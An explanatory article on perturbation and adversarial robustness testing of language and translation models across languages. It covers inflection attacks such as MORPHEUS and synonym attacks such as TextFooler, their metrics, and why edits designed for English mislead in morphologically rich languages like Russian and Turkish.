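# Testing the robustness of language models across languages: why text perturbations designed for English do not carry over unchanged

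## What a perturbation test measures, and what it assumes about a language

A perturbation test measures how much a language model's answers depend on the surface form of a text rather than its meaning. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer other text. Researchers usually grade a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a perturbation test, they also run it on copies of those questions with small, deliberate changes, called perturbations, such as a typo, a synonym, a new word ending, or two swapped words. If the correct answer stays the same, the model should still give it. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance under such changes.

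People often make typos, but benchmark text is clean, so an ordinary score can overstate how well a model will perform in use. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) perturbed six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the worst word-level change (typos, split or merged words, extra spaces) lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting. Both companies have since released newer models. A single perturbation also changed the ranking of six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 63% of cases.

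Those benchmarks are all in English, as is most research in the field. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) examined 461 papers given as talks at ACL 2021, a leading conference on computational linguistics, and found that almost 70% evaluated only on English. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) still describe earlier robustness work as largely English-centric. The standard perturbations were therefore developed for a language with an alphabet, spaces between words, few word endings and a fairly rigid word order. In a language that differs in one of these features, the same edit can make the test harder or easier, or fail to test robustness at all.

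### The four parts of a test

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using the line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Changing "film" to "films" reversed the classification from a version of BERT (a 2018 language model) that labels film reviews as positive or negative. No reader would think the extra "s" had changed the reviewer's opinion.

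To build a perturbation test, a researcher chooses a place in the text, changes it, checks that the meaning and the correct label have not changed, and compares the model's result with its result on the clean text. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for these experiments, has the same four components, named search method, transformation, constraints and goal function. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) sorted the published methods by these components and noted that many differ in only one of them.

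Where a perturbation is placed in the text affects what the test measures. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, put their typos in randomly chosen words, which estimates the effect of ordinary damage. Other researchers use a program that queries the model repeatedly to find the change that lowers performance most, which estimates something close to the worst case. The literature calls this an attack, even when nobody has an attacker in mind. It makes little sense to compare a drop from random typos with a drop from an attack, because they are different quantities.

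Much of the early work was weak at checking validity. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a range of published attacks on English text and showed the output to five annotators. For only about 10% of the examples did at least four annotators choose the original label. Morris and colleagues found the same problem in a well-known synonym attack, which had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". When they tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the apparent fragility had come from sentences that had changed meaning or failed the grammar check.

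Random surface noise preserves meaning much more often. In *Brittlebench*, 99.8% of the cases that the judges examined kept all the information needed to answer. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because a search that keeps whatever flips the model's label will collect edits that changed the meaning, and with it the correct label. The 99.8% figure holds for English readers and English edits, so anyone who applies the edits to another language has to repeat the check.

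Some perturbations should change the answer. CheckList, the testing method Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) present in *Beyond Accuracy*, tests these separately from perturbations that should not. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing the city name in a complaint to an airline. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." should not raise the sentiment score. Moradi and Samwald similarly insert and remove negations, and they count a proper reaction to the change as part of robustness.

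Whether an edit changes a sentence's meaning depends on the language. CheckList includes the pair "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which a model should treat as different questions. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, treated such pairs as duplicates every time. This was wrong because English uses word order to show who is hurting whom. In a language that shows this with an ending on the name, the names could swap places along with their endings without changing who is hurting whom.

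### Relative drop and attack success rate

Two measures recur in this literature. The relative drop is the loss of score divided by the clean score:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{perturbed}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Performance Drop Rate, which expresses the loss under perturbation as a share of the clean score. The paper used a relative measure because tasks have different metrics and models have different baselines, so raw point losses don't compare well. A loss of nine points is 10% of a clean score of 90 but 20% of a clean score of 45. A negative value means that the perturbation improved performance.

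Attack success rate looks at single inputs. Let $c$ be the number of inputs that the model answers correctly when they are clean, and $a$ the number of those that it answers wrongly after perturbation. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{a}{c}$$

(*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) prints this as a sum of one fraction per input, which would divide by zero wherever the model was wrong to begin with. The ratio of two counts avoids that.)

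The measures differ because a perturbation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. If that happens $b$ times and the score is accuracy, the relative drop is $(a-b)/c$. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 clean questions correctly, and after perturbation it gets 12 of those 80 wrong and 4 of the other 20 right. Its attack success rate is 15% and its relative drop is 10%. If an attack changes only inputs the model got right, $b = 0$ and the two measures are equal. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym attack that reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is 87% by either measure.

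Neither formula accounts for guessing, which matters when comparing languages. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) marks the guessing level on its charts for that reason. In one of its tasks, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing yields about 33% on this task, so RoBERTa, which began at 90.4%, would show a relative drop of about 63% if it were reduced to guessing. A model that began at 50% would show a relative drop of only about a third. A model can therefore look robust in a language where it was poor from the start, because its score had little room to fall.

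### How languages build words and sentences

Morphology is the way a language builds words from smaller meaningful parts. "Walked", for example, has a stem, *walk*, and an ending, *-ed*. An inflection is a change in a word's form that marks a grammatical feature such as tense, number or gender. English has far fewer inflections than many other languages. Linguists sort languages into types by how their words carry grammatical information.

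| Type | How words carry grammar | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic | Few endings or none; separate words and word order do the work | Vietnamese *nhà*, "house" or "houses" |
| Fusional | One ending carries several features at once | Spanish *comí*, "I ate": *-í* marks first person, singular and past |
| Agglutinative | A chain of endings, each with one feature | Turkish *evlerinizden*, "from your houses": *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-iniz* (your), *-den* (from) |
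| Templatic | Vowel patterns inside a root of consonants | Arabic *kitāb*, "book", and *kutub*, "books", from the root *k-t-b* |

Real languages mix these. English is mostly analytic, with fusional remnants such as "sang".

Agreement requires related words to share grammatical features such as number. Making "the old film" plural in English changes only the noun, while making *la película vieja* plural in Spanish changes all three words, to *las películas viejas*. The one-letter edit that caused BERT to make an error would leave a Spanish phrase visibly ungrammatical unless the tester also changed the surrounding words to agree.

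Case is marking on a noun that shows its role in the sentence. Turkish *Köpek adamı ısırdı* means "The dog bit the man", and the *-ı* on *adam*, "man", marks him as the one bitten. *Adamı köpek ısırdı* reverses the nouns but still means that the dog bit the man. Linguists call such word order free, although changing it usually affects tone and emphasis. English word order is comparatively fixed because little else in an English sentence shows who did what to whom. *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021), a study of word order that used only English data, notes as a limitation that languages with rich morphology often use word forms to express what English expresses through word order.

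A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A tokeniser splits the text into these tokens. A common method for building the list, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges it into a new piece, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. The tokeniser then keeps frequent words as single tokens and splits rare words into subwords, which are tokens that are parts of words.

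This is why a tiny typo can greatly change a model's input. "Language" may well be a single token, while Moradi and Samwald's "lnaguage" will probably split into several short pieces that rarely appeared together in the training data. The tokeniser also splits words by frequency rather than grammar, so it may not divide *evlerinizden* at the boundaries between its four parts. Ruder and colleagues collect evidence that byte-pair encoding matches morphology poorly, and that languages with productive word-building are at a disadvantage when many languages share one tokeniser.

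### Where the standard methods came from

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) is an early and widely copied source of character noise. Belinkov and Bisk added errors to French, German and Czech text and tested systems that translate it into English. They swapped two letters inside each word of four letters or more, scrambled all of a word's letters, or replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on that language's own keyboard. They also inserted real mistakes from Wikipedia edit histories and learners' essays. On German, one system's BLEU score, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, fell from 34.8 to 9.3 with swapped letters and to 6.4 with keyboard errors.

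The same study had already suggested that word endings could cause problems. Belinkov and Bisk ran the texts with real mistakes through Google's spell checker before translation. This raised Google Translate's score from 16.7 to 21.4 on French and from 18.6 to 25.0 on German, but lowered it from 12.3 to 11.2 on Czech. The checker often listed many possible forms for a misspelt Czech word, and they suspected that only a rich model of the grammar could pick the right one. Later catalogues mostly did not pursue this problem. Eger and Benz adopted the keyboard typo from Belinkov and Bisk and based it on an English keyboard.

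TextFooler attacks a model by replacing words with synonyms. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 candidate replacements from a table of word vectors (lists of numbers, arranged so that synonyms lie close together) and keeps those with the same part of speech. It then uses a second model to compare sentences and discards any candidate that changes the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidates change the model's predicted label, it chooses the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and goes on to the next word. Nearly every step uses a resource that Jin and colleagues could download for English.

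CheckList (2020) focused more on coverage than on damage. Testers use it to work through a list of capabilities, such as negation or the roles of people in a sentence, and to generate many cases from templates. Since then, researchers have mostly recombined these parts to test newer models, still using edits designed for English. *PromptRobust* applies TextFooler and one of CheckList's distraction tests to the instructions people give chatbots, and *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) adapts TextAttack's framework to attack Llama 3.

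### What the English methods take for granted

*Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020), the report of a workshop on languages that pack a very large amount of grammar into single words, lists some assumptions that usually go unstated in language research. One is that a technique that works on English will probably work on most languages, and another is that any stem has only a small number of forms. Perturbation tests rely on more specific assumptions, of which five matter most.

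1. Spaces mark words. Eger and Benz delete the space in "attacks are" to get "attacksare", and almost every method begins by picking a word. Chinese, Japanese and Thai normally put no spaces between words. There is nothing to delete, and picking a word first takes segmentation software, which makes errors of its own. Even with spaces, "one word in ten" is a different dose in Turkish, where one word can do the work of three in English.

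2. One key makes one letter. Moradi and Samwald turn "Minister" into "Monister" because *o* sits beside *i*. Many people who write Chinese type the sound of a word in Latin letters and let an input method, the software that turns keystrokes into characters, propose the characters. A slip there tends to produce a well-formed character with the wrong meaning. Zhao and colleagues, who use each language's own keyboard layout, confine themselves to alphabet-based scripts.

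3. Endings carry little meaning. Moradi and Samwald expect a model to shrug off "What do a barometer measure?", and in English that is fair. Roth and colleagues file MORPHEUS, an attack that changes only inflections, under synonym lists, since the forms share a base meaning. Eger and Benz cut off the last letter of a word because readers can easily supply it. Cut the last letter of *evlerinizden* and the result is *evlerinizde*, a correct Turkish word that means "in your houses". A model that changes its answer after that edit may have read the text properly.

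4. Order shows who did what. CheckList's question about Sean and Ethan depends on it. Moradi and Samwald shuffle neighbouring words to see whether a model attends to order at all, and a model that ignores order will miss a good deal of what an English sentence conveys. With case endings in place, much of the same information survives the shuffle, so a small drop in Turkish and a large drop in English could come from equally careful models.

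5. Good dictionaries and parsers exist. English testers have WordNet for synonyms, reliable taggers for parts of speech and a grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules. For many languages some of these are missing or poor, and a synonym list alone won't do where the replacement also needs the right ending. Good tools can fail too. *Exploring Probabilistic Soft Logic as a framework for integrating top-down and bottom-up processing* (2020) describes how the best parsers for standard German, where phrases move about freely, rely on case and other word-form information, and how learners' mistakes make that information unreliable. A perturbation that damages endings creates the same conditions on purpose, so the software that should check the perturbed sentence may go wrong at the very spot that needs checking.

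## Changing word endings

Many second-language speakers of English sometimes use the wrong form of a word, and speakers of some dialects use nonstandard forms. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, argued that language models should handle this variation, since second-language speakers number over 700 million, about two-thirds of all English speakers. To test how well models did, they wrote MORPHEUS, an attack that changes only inflections. A year later, two other researchers rebuilt it for eleven languages. Their results are the best available evidence on how an English perturbation behaves in languages where word endings carry more of the meaning than they do in English.

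### The English attack

MORPHEUS searches for the version of a sentence that hurts the model most. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ the correct answer, $f$ the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The program looks for

$$x' = \arg\max_{x_c} \mathcal{L}(y, f(x_c))$$

where $x_c$ stands for any copy of $x$ with changed inflections. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search is greedy, which means that it settles one word at a time. At each noun, verb or adjective, the program lists the word's other forms, runs the model on the sentence with each of them, and keeps the form that raises the loss most. It then goes on to the next word with that change in place. An English word usually has fewer than five forms, so this takes few queries. The program stops once the model's score reaches zero. If it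 gets to the end of the sentence without managing that, it tries again from the other end.

For example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A question-answering model answered the original question correctly, with 2018, but responded to the altered one that the passage contained no answer.

The method assumes that a word keeps its general meaning as long as its root stays the same. To help preserve meaning, Tan and colleagues also required each word to keep its part of speech, so "duck" the bird can become "ducks" but not "ducked". When they removed this restriction, models lost roughly another 10% of their original score, which they attributed to changes in meaning.

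They also checked the premise with people, and it held up fairly well for English. Crowd workers rated altered sentences that had badly damaged a model's output, 130 from each of two datasets. Native speakers of American English thought the altered version was at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original in 84% of ratings for quiz questions and 89% for news sentences. They were less convinced that the sentences were natural, and in 14% and 9% of ratings, respectively, they said that no human would have written them.

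On answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia, changing word endings lowered BERT's score from 81.2 to 57.5, a relative drop of 29%. Another copy of BERT, trained on an older version of the test in which every question has an answer, dropped by only 11%. Tan and colleagues suspect that a model that can answer "no answer" does so too readily when the grammar is odd. In translation from English to French, a strong system fell from 43.2 BLEU to 20.6, a drop of 52% (the paper prints 56%, which does not match its scores). Inflecting words at random, without any search, was enough to lower the system's score to 30.4.

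Some of these outputs are wrong by any standard. Changing two word endings made a translation model turn a sentence about Israeli warplanes into a French one about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of Congo. The failures in the question-answering models were fairly easy to fix. One extra round of training on randomly inflected text cut the performance drop of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, from 22% to 2% on the same altered questions, and to 5% when Tan and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained model.

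### Rebuilding the attack for eleven languages

Jayanthi and Pratapa (2021), in *A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation*, turned the direction round and tested translation into English. MORPHEUS could inflect only English words, so they took their word forms from UniMorph, a public collection of inflection tables for over 100 languages. Each UniMorph entry links an inflected form to its dictionary form and to a set of labels for its grammatical features, as Kirov, Cotterell and colleagues (2018) explain in *UniMorph 2.0*. The German verb *abspielen*, "to play", has an entry for *abgespielt* with the labels for a past participle and another for *abspielend* with those for a present participle. Since every language uses the same set of labels, a program can change "singular" to "plural" and read off the new form without any grammar rules of its own. (The same tables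 can supply the right form of a word for a blank in a test template.)

Their version, MORPHEUS-MULTILINGUAL, works like this:

1. It looks up the possible forms of each noun, verb and adjective in the sentence. Some dictionaries cover less than that. The German one has no adjectives.
2. For words missing from the dictionary, a second program generates the forms. This program learned from UniMorph's tables to turn a dictionary form and a set of labels into an inflected word.
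3. It builds a variant of the sentence by picking one form at random for every word it can inflect, and repeats this 50 times.
4. It translates the variants and scores each translation against a human one with chrF, which measures how many character sequences two texts share.
5. It keeps the variant with the lowest score. If no variant scores below the original sentence, the original stays in the test set unchanged.

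Jayanthi and Pratapa preferred chrF to BLEU for choosing the worst variant because BLEU compares whole words. If a translation has "player" where the human translator wrote "players", BLEU counts the word as wrong, while chrF gives it most of the credit.

Random sampling made the attack almost 20 times faster than the greedy search, but it is a different test. Some Russian words have up to 24 forms, and two words with 24 forms each allow 576 combinations, so 50 samples will often miss the most damaging one. More importantly, the greedy search changes a word only if the change worsens the model's performance, while the sampler picks a random form for every word it can. The number of edits the sampler makes in a sentence therefore depends on how many of its words the dictionary and the generating program can handle.

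The generating program also makes mistakes. Jayanthi and Pratapa kept only languages on which it was right more than 80% of the time, so it could still produce many invented words. One of their sample German sentences contains *wissten*, but the correct past tense of *wissen* ("to know") is *wussten*. An Estonian sentence contains *laptegs*, which is not a word. A reader would take these for spelling mistakes, and to that extent the attack tests robustness to typos.

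The translation systems are outdated by now. Jayanthi and Pratapa trained a small one for each language on transcripts of TED talks, with at most 211,000 sentence pairs. The table lists the relative drop in BLEU and, in the last column, the noise ratio, which compares the change in the translation with the change in the source.

| Source language | Training pairs | BLEU, clean | BLEU, perturbed | Relative drop | Noise ratio |
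|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 208,000 | 25.64 | 11.70 | 54% | 1.03 |
| Turkish | 182,000 | 27.77 | 18.90 | 32% | 1.43 |
| Georgian | 13,000 | 5.83 | 4.92 | 16% | 2.49 |
| Hebrew | 211,000 | 40.06 | 33.94 | 15% | 1.56 |
| Czech | 103,000 | 29.35 | 26.58 | 9% | 2.11 |
| Slovene | 19,000 | 11.53 | 10.48 | 9% | 3.23 |
| German | 168,000 | 34.15 | 31.29 | 8% | 1.82 |
| Estonian | 10,000 | 6.68 | 6.53 | 2% | 4.72 |
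| Ukrainian | 108,000 | 25.83 | 25.66 | 1% | 2.96 |
| Lithuanian | 41,000 | 18.88 | 18.82 | 0% | 3.42 |
| Swedish | 56,000 | 36.93 | 36.84 | 0% | 3.48 |

The drops are not a reliable ranking of languages from Russian as the most fragile to Swedish as the safest. Russian and Ukrainian are close relatives with similar case systems, yet their drops are near opposite ends of the range. Jayanthi and Pratapa also attacked two much stronger systems from a 2019 translation competition, using news text, and German lost 31% (48.40 to 33.43) instead of 8%, while Russian lost 52% (38.33 to 18.50). The Georgian and Estonian systems could hardly translate even unaltered text, and the Estonian system translated one such sentence as "They like that overdights like this."

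### The coach and the player

One of the Russian sentences in the attack was *Trener polnost'yu podderzhal igroka*, "The coach fully supported the player." *Trener*, "coach", is in the nominative, the case for the subject. The *-a* on *igroka*, "player", marks the accusative, the case for the object. The attack swapped the two cases to produce *Trenera polnost'yu podderzhal igrok*, which has the same word order but means that the player fully supported the coach.

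The system translated it as "The coach was fully supported by the player," which is correct and keeps the coach at the front, as the Russian does. The test still counts this as damage because it compares the new translation with a human translation of the original sentence.

So the premise of MORPHEUS holds for the word but not for the sentence, because *trenera* still means "coach" but its ending shows a Russian reader who supported whom. The premise seemed safe in English because word order carries that information, and a wrong ending usually conflicts with another word that reveals the right reading. Swapping two case endings in Russian has the same effect as swapping "Sean" and "Ethan" in CheckList's English question, so a good model should change its answer. The attack still expects the original answer, even though the swap has turned an invariance test into a directional test.

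The reversal required both edits. If only *trener* had changed, the sentence would have had two objects and no subject, and a reader would have noticed the error. Sampling a new form for every word at once makes well-formed reversals more likely, and choosing the worst of 50 variants favours them, because a correct translation of a reversed sentence scores badly. Jayanthi and Pratapa recognised the problem and left it to future work. They did not count how often it happened, so nobody can subtract these cases from the Russian drop of 54%.

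Changing a noun's number causes the same problem, but a milder one. If a singular noun becomes plural, a correct translation should also use the plural, and it will lose points for doing so. Other drops in score come from the way translations are scored. The German system first produced "Dinosaur used camouflage to evade its enemies", which matched the human translation exactly. After two word endings were changed, it produced "Dinosaur Use camouflage to dodge his enemy", and the chrF score fell by almost half, though most of the meaning survived.

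Many of the mistranslations were real errors, however. A sentence about a grandfather who was an extraordinary man of his time came out as "My grandfather is incredibly harmful." Other cases are hard to judge. The system originally translated one sentence as saying that corporal punishment "is not uncommon", but after the attack it produced "We don't have corporal punishment at all." Jayanthi and Pratapa list this as a good example of the attack at work. But the attack had given the word for "corporal" a genitive ending, and Russian uses the genitive for things that are absent, so the new translation may reflect the changed endings rather than a mistake by the system. Only a Russian speaker can decide what the altered sentence means, if it means anything.

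Tan and colleagues made models robust by training them on altered sentences with the original answers, which assumes that the alterations preserve meaning. Doing this in Russian, with no check on meaning, would teach a system to mistranslate *Trenera podderzhal igrok* ("The player supported the coach") as "The coach supported the player". Jayanthi and Pratapa tried such training only on Slovene, where it lowered BLEU slightly, from 10.48 to 10.30. They suspect that the training set was too small.

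### The noise ratio

If the translation ought to change when the source changes, a plain drop in BLEU is the wrong measure. Jayanthi and Pratapa therefore also report the noise ratio, which comes from Anastasopoulos (2019), in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*. Let $s$ be the clean source sentence and $t$ its translation, and let $\tilde{s}$ and $\tilde{t}$ be the perturbed source and its translation. Then

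$$NR = \frac{100 - \text{BLEU}(t, \tilde{t})}{100 - \text{BLEU}(s, \tilde{s})}$$

The ratio divides the change in the translation by the change in the source text, using BLEU to compare the two versions of each. A ratio above 1 means that the system magnified the change, and a ratio below 1 means that the system reduced it. Anastasopoulos points out that one published criterion for a successful attack on a translation system is equivalent to this ratio exceeding 1.

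Russian has the worst result of the eleven languages by BLEU but the best by noise ratio, while Swedish has the best by BLEU and the second worst by noise ratio. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an attack changes a Russian text so much that its BLEU against the original is 30, and the new translation scores 28 against the old one. The translation has changed a lot, but the noise ratio is only 72/70, or 1.03. Now suppose an attack finds almost nothing to change in a Swedish text, so the source still scores 98 and the translation 93. The translation has barely changed, but the ratio is 7/2, or 3.5. Both ratios are close to the real ones.

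Jayanthi and Pratapa conclude that the Russian system is quite robust. They also find that the ratio falls as the training data grows, and take this to mean that systems with enough data cope well with changed endings. There are reasons to doubt both conclusions.

It isn't clear what a good ratio is. Anastasopoulos defines a perfectly robust system as one that gives the same translation with or without the error, which would make the ratio 0. Jayanthi and Pratapa consider a ratio of about 1 ideal, because a change in the source should show up in the translation. Zero is right for a wrong ending that leaves the meaning clear, but something nearer 1 may be right for the example of the coach and the player. The Russian test set contains both kinds of edit in unknown proportions, so no single target ratio suits the whole set.

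The ratio also tends to move towards 1 as the number of edits increases. Neither distance can exceed 100, so once most of the source has changed, the translation cannot change much more than the source did. Anastasopoulos's results on English learners' essays fit this. The ratio was 2.12 for beginners' essays, which had 3.4 corrections per sentence, and 2.73 for advanced learners' essays, which had 1.8. Russian had by far the most edits of the eleven languages, which alone would lower its ratio.

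The apparent effect of training data may have the same cause. Czech and Ukrainian had almost equal amounts of data, but the attack changed much less of the Ukrainian text, and Ukrainian has the higher ratio (2.96 against 2.11). Georgian and Estonian both had very little data, and Estonian, which had fewer edits, has the higher ratio (4.72 against 2.49). The study covers eleven languages, and three of those with the most training data were also among those that lost most, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

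Anastasopoulos notes that the formula assumes the source and translation are about equally long, which is roughly true of English and German. But a Turkish sentence usually has fewer words than its English translation, so one changed word is a larger share of the source, which makes the ratio look better than it should.

### Why Russian fell furthest

Jayanthi and Pratapa tested whether changing word endings harms model performance more in languages with richer morphology. They measured richness by dividing the number of words in a language's inflection tables by the number of forms, so a low figure means many forms per word. The figure is 0.016 for Turkish, or about 60 forms per word, and 0.210 for German, or about five. This measure predicted neither the drop in BLEU nor the noise ratio.

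The number of edits did predict the drop. The attack changed a median of five words per sentence in Russian and one in Turkish, the next highest. Among the four Slavic languages, Russian had by far the most edits, followed by Czech, Slovene and, a long way behind, Ukrainian. The drops follow the same order, at 54%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Jayanthi and Pratapa attribute the number of edits to the size of the UniMorph dictionaries, which cover about 28,000 words in Russian and fewer than 1,000 in Estonian. Swedish looks robust mainly because the attack changed very few words in it.

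Dictionary size doesn't fully explain the results. The German dictionary, with about 15,000 words, is more than four times the size of the Turkish one, yet performance fell far more in Turkish. One likely reason is that many German nouns look the same in several cases, so a random draw often returns the original spelling. A Turkish noun has a distinct form for almost every combination of features. If so, morphology affects the result by determining how many edits are possible.

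To estimate roughly how much each type of edit lowers chrF, Jayanthi and Pratapa split each sentence's loss equally among its edits and averaged the shares. In the worst-case sentences, changing the case of a noun lowered chrF by 6.7% in Russian, 10.3% in Ukrainian and 14.4% in Turkish. Ukrainian thus lost more per case change than Russian, though it lost almost nothing overall. These figures don't rank the languages reliably either, because the Ukrainian figure rests on few edits and dividing a Russian sentence's loss among five edits is bound to make each share small. But they show that the ranking in the table can reverse once edits are counted. Across all sampled variants, not just the worst, a Russian case change lowered chrF by only 1.2%.

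The study shows that the drops in performance reflect how much text the attack managed to change. The number of edits differed between languages, so the results don't show that rich morphology is harmless.

### What learners actually write

The changed endings were meant to imitate human mistakes, so Jayanthi and Pratapa also tested the two 2019 systems on real ones. They used two learner corpora, one German and one Russian, which are collections of essays by language learners in which experts have corrected and labelled the errors. They corrected every error except those in word endings and other morphology, then compared each system's translation of this text with its translation of the fully corrected text. If the remaining errors made no difference, the two translations would be identical and score 100.

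The Russian translations had a BLEU score of 85.8 and the German ones 89.6. Jayanthi and Pratapa read some of the differences and judged that the source text justified most of them. The same two systems had lost 52% and 31% under the attack. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because one is measured against human translations and the other against the system's own output, but learners' errors clearly did much less harm.

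The Russian corpus helps to explain why. Rozovskaya and Roth (2019), who describe it in *Grammar Error Correction in Morphologically Rich Languages*, found that 6.3% of its 206,000 words needed correcting. Spelling errors were the most common, followed by noun case errors, at 7.6 per 1,000 words. Errors in noun case, adjective case, noun number and verb agreement together occurred about once every five sentences, whereas the attack typically made five changes per sentence. Jayanthi and Pratapa concede that this many edits make sentences unrealistic.

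These writers were fairly advanced, though. They were students at an American university, and some had grown up hearing Russian at home. Rozovskaya and Roth cite for comparison an Arabic learner corpus in which 28.7% of words contained errors. Russian written by beginners would be a harder test than the one these systems passed.

Errors made by English learners support the same conclusion. Anastasopoulos looked at how the system that won a 2018 English-to-German translation competition handled sentences with a single error. Averaged over the types of error, the translation was identical to that of the corrected sentence 11% of the time. The figure was highest, at 22%, for errors of verb inflection and subject-verb agreement, and was 6% for wrongly chosen nouns. A wrong verb ending in English leaves the meaning clear, but a wrong noun changes the meaning, so the translation should change too.

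Researchers could now repeat the learner check in more languages. Masciolini, Caines and colleagues (2025), in *The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL*, released essays with corrections in twelve European languages, seven of which are among Jayanthi and Pratapa's eleven. The twelve include Ukrainian and Swedish, which the attack barely tested. The collection omits the original error labels because they differed between sources, so researchers would first have to identify the errors in endings again.

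### Newer models

In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) ran MORPHEUS on four more recent translation models, with English and French as source languages. They scored the output with COMET, a neural metric whose scores match human judgments better than BLEU's do. The attack lowered scores by 2.6 to 5.1 points, from clean scores of roughly 65 to 76. Training on altered sentences reduced the drop to less than one point in every case.

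In their most useful comparison for other languages, a simpler one, they switched just one noun per sentence between singular and plural. This lowered the four models' scores by 0.66 to 0.97 points in English-to-Spanish translation and by 0.31 to 0.60 in French-to-Spanish, and each model's score fell less on French than on English. Agreement plausibly explains the difference. French articles and many adjectives also show number, so when only the noun is wrong, the words around it still show the right number.

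Issam and colleagues found signs of this inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to spot the altered noun from the model's internal representation of it. The classifier's best F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.84 for French and 0.48 for English. French no longer had an advantage under the full MORPHEUS attack, which can change many words in one sentence. Two models lost more performance on French and two lost more on English.

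General-purpose language models are probably more robust than the systems of 2021. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that recent multilingual translation models and large language models were far more robust to many kinds of noise than earlier systems, even when both translated clean text equally well. The noise they mention is mostly spelling errors and abbreviations. Romanou and colleagues found that word-level noise lowered commercial models' scores on English benchmarks about as much as it lowered those of open-weight models. Neither result shows how much changed word endings in Russian or Turkish would affect a current model, and nobody seems to have rerun the eleven-language attack on one.

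Recent work instead tests whether models can distinguish correct endings from incorrect ones. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages, built from UniMorph and a collection of grammatically annotated text. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, such as "The boys walk" and "The boys walks", and a model passes if it gives the correct one the higher probability.

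Jumelet and colleagues also added a check that MORPHEUS-MULTILINGUAL lacks. Before using a type of change in a language, they counted how often the supposedly wrong form occurs in real text. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 99% of the time in Dutch but 16% in Turkish. *Oğlanlar yürüyor*, "the boys are walking", has a singular verb and is good Turkish, so they discarded pairs of this kind. Anyone who perturbs endings could use the same check to separate errors from acceptable alternatives. It would not catch the example of the coach and the player, because the altered sentence there is grammatical but means something else.

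The two best of the 42 models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, both chose correctly in 90% of cases on average. They scored about 99% in English, but 81% and 78% in the 60% of languages with the least text on the web. A model that can't tell two endings apart would look robust when a tester swaps them, because its output would change little and its score would drop only slightly.

Case endings may be where this is most likely to happen. *MultiBLiMP* covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. In Ukrainian, according to *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subject-verb agreement is the part of the grammar that current models already handle well. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) tests case directly in Georgian, where the subject's ending depends partly on the verb's tense. The models it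 covers chose the right word form 88.6% of the time when the nominative was correct, but only 48.8% for the dative and 24.4% for the ergative, the case used for the subjects of many past-tense verbs.

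## Replacing words where grammar requires agreement

Synonym replacement should test only whether a model recognises the same meaning in different words, without changing the sentence's grammar. In a language with agreement or case, it often introduces wrong endings, because the tester takes the synonym from a list in one form and the sentence needs it in another. MORPHEUS produces such errors on purpose, but here they are unintentional and the test doesn't count them.

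### How well the method works in English

TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's confidence falls when each is deleted, finds substitutes using word vectors, and filters them by part of speech and by how similar the new sentence is to the original. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score. They skip function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

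Later attacks mostly keep this procedure but get their substitutes elsewhere. Some use WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Others use a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict missing words. The program hides a word and uses the model's top predictions as substitutes.

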